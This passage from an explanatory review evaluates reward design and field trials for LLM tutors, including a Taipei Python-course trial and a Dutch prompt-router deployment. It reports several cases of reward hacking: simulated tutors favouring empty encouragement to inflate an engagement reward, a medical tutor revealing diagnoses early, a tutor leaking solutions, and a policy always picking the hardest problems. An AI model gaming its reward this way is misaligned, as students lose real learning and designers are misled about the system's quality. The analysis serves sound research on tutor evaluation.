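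Favouring quizzes isn't obviously bad teaching, given how well self-testing did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. The simulation's real flaw is that it doesn't distinguish quizzes that strengthen memory from quizzes that only confirm what the student knows, so a tutor trained in it can't learn when a quiz or a review would be most useful.

### Planted failures and unplanned ones

Olukola and Rahimi chose an action that would fool an engagement reward, and the simulated tutors often selected it. This proves that the failure is possible when such an action exists, but doesn't show how common it is. A real tutor trained on a similar mixture might spend 2% of its turns on empty encouragement or 60%, and the simulated figure of 32.6% doesn't indicate which is more likely. Olukola and Rahimi call their version of encouragement a worst case, because real encouragement may keep a struggling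 student working. Part of a real learning gain can then come from engagement.

Failures that nobody planted give designers better reason to worry. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), which trains a tutor to teach groups of medical students to reason about cases, first tried a reward that emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis. The tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early. The revised reward added a veto for unsafe or incorrect medical content and scored the tutor on three separate criteria, so a good teaching style couldn't make up for a factual mistake. Similarly, TutorRL's tutor often leaked solutions when it was trained without a penalty for doing so. To estimate how common such failures are, researchers would have to train tutors on many rewards that designers use, without selecting the ones they expect to fail.

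A designer can still use a simulation to decide what to measure. In the Python course, an encouragement earns more than a typical teaching action only if it raises engagement by at least 0.56 more than the teaching action does, since 0.3 × 3 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5. If the difference in a real tutor's data were only 0.2 on the same scale, the encouragement would earn 0.18 more than teaching for engagement but 0.5 less for mastery, so teaching would earn the higher reward.

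## Field trials: do the trained tutors teach people?

Researchers have tested most trained LLM tutors only on simulated students or with judges of teaching quality. Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies in their review by the strongest evidence each one gives about learners:

| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| How well a component or a single reply works | 12 |
| Judged teaching quality | 49 |
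| What the student did next in the task or conversation | 17 |
| What people had learned | 9 |
| What people remembered later or could apply to new material | 1 |

Many of these studies were not designed to show that anyone learned, because they are about judges, datasets or simulated students. It is more worrying that, of the 15 studies Adak and colleagues coded as training a tutor or optimising its policy specifically for teaching, only one measured human learning. None of the 14 studies that used simulated students measured it. The other nine studies that measured learning tested tutors without such training, so they can show that an LLM tutor helps, but not which reward produces a good one.

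The single study in the last row concerns maths practice in which students had to master each topic. Adak and colleagues cite it as evidence that immediate success and lasting learning need not go together, as in the experiment on rereading and self-testing. Their review leaves out at least one live deployment of a trained tutor, in the Netherlands. But its only trial of whether a trained tutor helps people learn is the best evidence available, because the trial was large, long and randomised.

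### Five months of Python in Taipei

Chung and colleagues ran a Python course in ten Taipei high schools in the first half of 2025. All students watched the same video lectures and practised on the same website, where a GPT-4o chatbot answered questions. It was instructed not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. Each of the ten modules had a bank of 40 problems. Students usually had to solve 15 of them, and had to finish each one before moving on to the next.

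The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two groups. The control group got a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem (easy, medium, hard or very hard). Both groups had to solve at least two problems at each of the three upper levels. At the end, everyone took a written exam in school, without AI or digital devices. Students had a reason to try, because those who passed the exam and had done the homework earned a government-endorsed certificate they could use in college applications.

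The trial therefore tests a policy for choosing problems rather than writing replies, so it can't show whether the rewards in TutorRL or EDUARDO would help people.

Chung and colleagues also varied the chatbot's teaching style. They randomly gave students a chatbot that asked them to explain their reasoning, one that drilled them with quick feedback, or one that acted as a study partner. Exam scores didn't differ clearly between the three styles, but the data don't rule out a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so this is not good evidence that style doesn't matter.

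### A reward for the right difficulty

The algorithm's reward depended on whether the difficulty of each problem suited the student's current skill, not on exam results or estimated mastery. Chung and colleagues considered rewarding mastery but thought this would ignore whether students stayed engaged and found the problems challenging but worthwhile.

To judge what suits a student, the program needs a model of how she learns. It measures skill by effort, meaning the number of serious attempts she needs to solve a problem. As she practises, the effort falls towards a minimum that differs between students. Call the part of the fall still to come the gap, and set it to 1 at the start of a module. After each problem,

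$$\text{gap}_{\text{next}} = \text{gap} \times e^{-\tau\,(1.2 + a)}$$

where τ is the student's learning speed and a is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. The right difficulty is easy while the gap is above 0.6, medium down to 0.4, hard down to 0.2, and very hard at 0.2 or below. A problem at the right level earns a reward of 1, and each level of mismatch costs 0.25. The researchers set these thresholds by hand after looking at data from a pilot course.

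The program has no direct measure of the gap or the learning speed, so it estimates them from the number of times a student changes the logic or approach of their code, which an LLM counted by reading each student's successive versions. Right and wrong answers are no use for this because students keep trying until they succeed and rarely succeed the first time. The raw number of submissions is a poor measure because some students resubmit after every change of spacing. In the researchers' analysis, it explained 8% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 14% for the LLM's count.

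A method called a particle filter turns the counts into an estimate. It keeps a list of possible learners, called particles, whose learning speeds and effort levels come from the records of earlier students. Each particle has a weight, which rises if that learner would probably have needed the same number of attempts as the student. Suppose two particles have equal weights, and one predicts an average of three attempts at the next problem while the other predicts six. If the student needs three, the weights become 72% and 28%.

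According to the supplement, students' conversations with the chatbot affected the system only through the starting weights, although the main text describes them as part of the continuing feedback. Before each module, a separate model predicted whether the student would be a fast or slow learner, based partly on an LLM's ratings of how she had used the chatbot. On pilot data, the model classified 73 of 102 cases correctly with these ratings and 71 without them. The ratings did more to improve its ranking of cases from slow to fast.

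To choose a problem, the program simulated 50 possible futures of ten problems for each of the four difficulty levels, then picked the level with the highest average total reward. Looking ten problems ahead made little difference in simulated courses, where the full planner earned 94.2% of the maximum reward and a version that considered only the next problem earned 93.1%.

### How the reward could go wrong

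This reward has a loophole, because a tutor that sets only very hard problems can score almost as well as the matching policy. For a student with a learning speed of 0.3, the matching policy sets two easy problems, one medium and one hard, which bring the gap down from 1 to about 0.10, and then sets very hard ones for the rest of the module. It earns the full 15 points for 15 problems. A tutor that sets very hard problems from the start earns 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. By then the gap is 0.08, so very hard problems are the right ones and each of the other 13 earns a full point, for a total of 14 out of 15.

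The tutor loses so little because, in this model, harder problems always teach faster. Simulated students never give up, and they learn something even from problems far beyond them. A tutor that sets very hard problems therefore soon has a student who is ready for them. Even with a slow learner, with a speed of 0.1, the tutor would earn 12.75 points.

Chung and colleagues ran into this when they trained a neural network by trial and error on the same reward in simulation. The network learned to choose the hardest level every time, and it chose other levels only after they added a larger penalty for hard problems at the start of a module. The planner used in the schools didn't always choose the hardest level, but it also tended to choose harder problems. With simulated slow learners, it chose problems with an average difficulty of 2.68 on the scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.27 for a planner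 that knew each student's true learning speed.

The exam makes the trial valuable because a tutor that overwhelmed its students could do well on the difficulty reward, but those students would probably do poorly on the exam.

### The exam results

Students with the adaptive sequence averaged about 35.5 points on the exam, compared with 31.8 for the control group, a difference of 0.156 standard deviations (p = 0.03). After adjusting for students' backgrounds, schools and year groups, the difference was 0.150, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28.

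The trial had about 385 students in each group, far more than most tutoring experiments but only about half the 700 per group needed to detect a difference of 0.15 with 80% power. If the true effect is 0.15, a trial of this size had slightly more than a 50% chance of finding a significant result. Without the adjustments, an estimate had to be above 0.14 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.10, any significant estimate would have been too large.

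The benefit seems to have gone mainly to beginners. Students who described themselves as new to Python gained 0.215 standard deviations (p = 0.01), and those with some skill gained 0.008. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker (p = 0.07). The gain was also larger in less selective schools (0.17) than in more selective ones (0.04), though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Chung and colleagues suggest, based on this difference, that adaptive practice could narrow the gap between schools.

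These results cover 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Following their preregistered plan, the researchers excluded 94 students who did not take the exam and 29 in one classroom whom the exam supervisors flagged for cheating. They made an additional decision to exclude 154 final-year students. Those students took a faster course, and technical delays meant that the adaptive algorithm started a month late, about halfway through the course.

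Leaving out the final-year students is reasonable if the aim is to test a working algorithm, and the groups lost almost the same share of students overall, 26.7% of the control group and 26.2% of the other. But with the final-year students included, the headline estimate falls to 0.116 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The lower figure may be more relevant to a school deciding whether to adopt such a system, because the school would have to deal with late starts and broken connections too.

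Other recent trials of adaptive sequencing have had mixed results. Chung and colleagues list one with 2,901 secondary school students in Britain, where test scores were significantly higher than with the existing curriculum. In another they list, with 3,602 middle-school students, an adaptive policy did not clearly beat random choices. The trial closest in design compared deep reinforcement learning with problems in order of difficulty and found no significant difference among 212 undergraduates. With so few students, it could easily have missed an effect of 0.15.

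### Six to nine months of schooling?

Chung and colleagues say that the gain is equivalent to as much as six to nine months of extra schooling by some estimates. The calculation divides the gain of 0.15 standard deviations by the 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations that students in strong school systems learn in a year, which gives between half and three quarters of a year.

But those yearly figures describe broad skills that students build over many years. A beginner who takes a Python course improves far more than 0.3 standard deviations on a Python exam. Suppose the five-month course raised scores by a full standard deviation, which is plausible for students who started from nothing. Then 0.15 is 15% of what the course taught, or about three weeks of it. That is still a good result for changing only the order and difficulty of the problems. The researchers warn that the conversion may differ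 between subjects, but the paper's abstract gives the larger figure without that warning.

### Did engagement produce the gain?

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to look for why students did better. This splits an effect into an indirect part, which passes through a measured quantity, and a direct part, which doesn't. The measured quantities were the time students spent on the website and the number of attempts they made.

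Students with the adaptive sequence made about 77 more attempts over the course. Among students with the same kind of sequence, each extra attempt was associated with an exam score about 0.002 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives 77 × 0.002 ≈ 0.15 standard deviations, which is the whole effect.

| Quantity | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the website | 0.185 | −0.030 |
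| Number of attempts | 0.149 | 0.003 |

Both groups completed nearly the same number of problems, so the extra effort went into each one. The paper describes the gain as needing no extra instruction time, which is true of the lectures, but these students practised for longer. A diagram in the supplement shows a difference of 173 seconds per problem, which would add up to about seven hours over 150 problems.

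Chung and colleagues caution that the indirect effect may not be causal, because nobody randomised engagement. A motivated student makes more attempts and also does better on the exam for other reasons, which would inflate the 0.002. They calculate that the indirect effect would disappear if the unmeasured causes of engagement and of exam scores had a correlation of about 0.3, and motivation alone might produce a correlation that large. The two groups may also have differed in motivation from the start. In the baseline survey, 43.5% of students with the adaptive sequence and 32.0% of the control group said they were taking the course to learn skills for the AI era. Adjusting for this answer and the other background measures barely changed the main result, but one survey question measures only part of a student's motivation.

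Difficulty is a more serious objection to this explanation. The adaptive sequence contained harder problems on average, and harder problems take more time and more attempts. In the algorithm's model, a student of fixed skill needs four times as many serious attempts at a very hard problem as at an easy one. Some of the extra "engagement" must therefore come from the extra difficulty, and practising on harder problems may itself explain why the students learned more.

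The researchers try to rule this out with their pilot course, in which some students got problems of random difficulty. They found no significant link between difficulty and exam scores, but the analysis included only 28 students. It estimated a gain of 0.42 standard deviations for each level of difficulty, give or take about 0.7. At that rate, if the adaptive group's problems were a third of a level harder, the difference would account for nearly the whole result in the main trial. The pilot also suggested that harder problems mostly help experienced students, whereas beginners gained in the main trial. This is evidence against difficulty as the full explanation, but it is weak because the pilot sample was so small.

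A third group would have settled the question if each student in it had received the sequence of problems that the algorithm chose for another student. The average difficulty would then have matched the adaptive group's, so any difference between the two groups would have come from fitting the problems to the student.

### Why not reward engagement, then?

If more attempts led to better exam results, it is tempting to reward a tutor for attempts, which are available immediately. The mediation analysis even seems to support it. A direct effect near zero is what surrogacy requires of an early measurement. (The support is loose, since the direct effect could lie anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.14.)

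But the analysis compares two policies, and neither was optimized to raise the number of attempts. A tutor rewarded for attempts could score much higher by constantly setting very hard problems. A student who was completely stuck would add especially many attempts, because the website doesn't let students move on until they have solved the current problem. If the tutor collected 770 extra attempts this way, the figure of 0.002 per attempt would predict a gain of 1.5 standard deviations, even though most students would have learned little and some would have quit. The planted encouragement in the simulated Python course exploited an engagement reward in much the same way.

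Even when a tutor isn't rewarded for engagement, more engagement doesn't always bring more learning. Adak and colleagues describe a test in which Ruffle&Riley, a conversational tutor from 2024, increased engagement but had no significant short-term learning advantage over reading. They also cite a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's LLM tutor, in which giving students access did not automatically lead to much real tutoring. A tutor can't teach students who don't use it, so designers have good reason to monitor engagement and investigate when it falls, but that is different from rewarding the tutor for every additional minute.

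Chung and colleagues did this the safer way round. They rewarded suitable difficulty, measured engagement afterwards, and judged the system by the exam.

### Choosing prompts for Dutch students

The Dutch deployment tested a judged score with real students. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) worked with the tutoring company Futurewhiz on a chatbot for high-school subjects. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small program, called a router, to choose one of 20 sets of teaching instructions for it, depending on the subject and topic. For example, under one set the chatbot guides the student with questions, and under another the student explains the topic to it.

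The reward is a form of judged quality that covers the student's side of the conversation as well as the tutor's. It doesn't measure time or activity, although the paper's subtitle refers to better engagement. After each conversation, GPT-5-mini checks 14 yes-or-no features, such as whether the tutor gave step-by-step support and whether the student showed understanding or curiosity. The score is a weighted sum of these features, with each weight based on how closely the feature matched people's labels of learning outcomes.

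In simulation the router averaged 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the company's existing instructions. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned real students to one or the other in March and April 2026, and analysed 656 conversations with 359 students. The router scored 0.565 and the existing instructions 0.569, so the router's advantage had disappeared. The trial was not an exact test of the simulation result, because the live router began with only 2,000 steps of simulated training instead of 16,000 and then learned from each day's conversations.

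The teaching style the router learned to use with real students is perhaps more informative than its score. In simulation, it came to prefer some version of an analytical style in 11 of 13 subjects, but with real students it shifted towards step-by-step support. If the simulated students had responded to teaching as real ones do, the preferred style should not have changed so much. The sparse live data could also have contributed, since some subjects had only a handful of conversations.

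The score depends much more on who the student is than on which instructions the chatbot has, and no amount of live data would fix that. Simulated students averaged 0.733 when they played a motivated role and 0.544 when they played an unmotivated one. That difference of 0.19 is four times the router's advantage in simulation. Comparing large random groups evens out the differences between students on average, but those differences still add a lot of noise to the reward from each conversation.

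The main evidence that the score is worth raising is that conversations had a higher average score when students went on to do exercises than when they didn't (0.599 compared with 0.560, p = 0.04). But motivated students would produce this pattern even if the teaching had no effect, because their conversations score higher and they do more exercises.

With the existing instructions, 19.6% of conversations led to exercises, compared with 19.1% when the router used the instructions it rated highest. In a fifth of its conversations, the router instead picked at random, favouring highly rated instructions, and 28.1% of those conversations led to exercises. Chang and colleagues report that this increase was not statistically significant. If the conversations were split evenly between the two arms, only about 65 had randomly picked instructions, and the increase would be about 1.4 standard errors.

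The router's only clear effect was to shorten conversations of at least five turns by about three turns (p = 0.007). Chang and colleagues count this as efficiency because scores did not fall. In Taipei, extra time was offered as the explanation for the gain, whereas here less time counts as the improvement. Either reading could be right for its own setting, but a shorter conversation can also mean that the student got an answer and left, and only a later test could distinguish that from efficiency.

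The study has no such test of retention. It compared the conversations with results from exercises done the same day. Only about one conversation in five had these results, and they came from students who chose to keep practising. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in simulation did not lead to statistically significant learning outcomes for real students.
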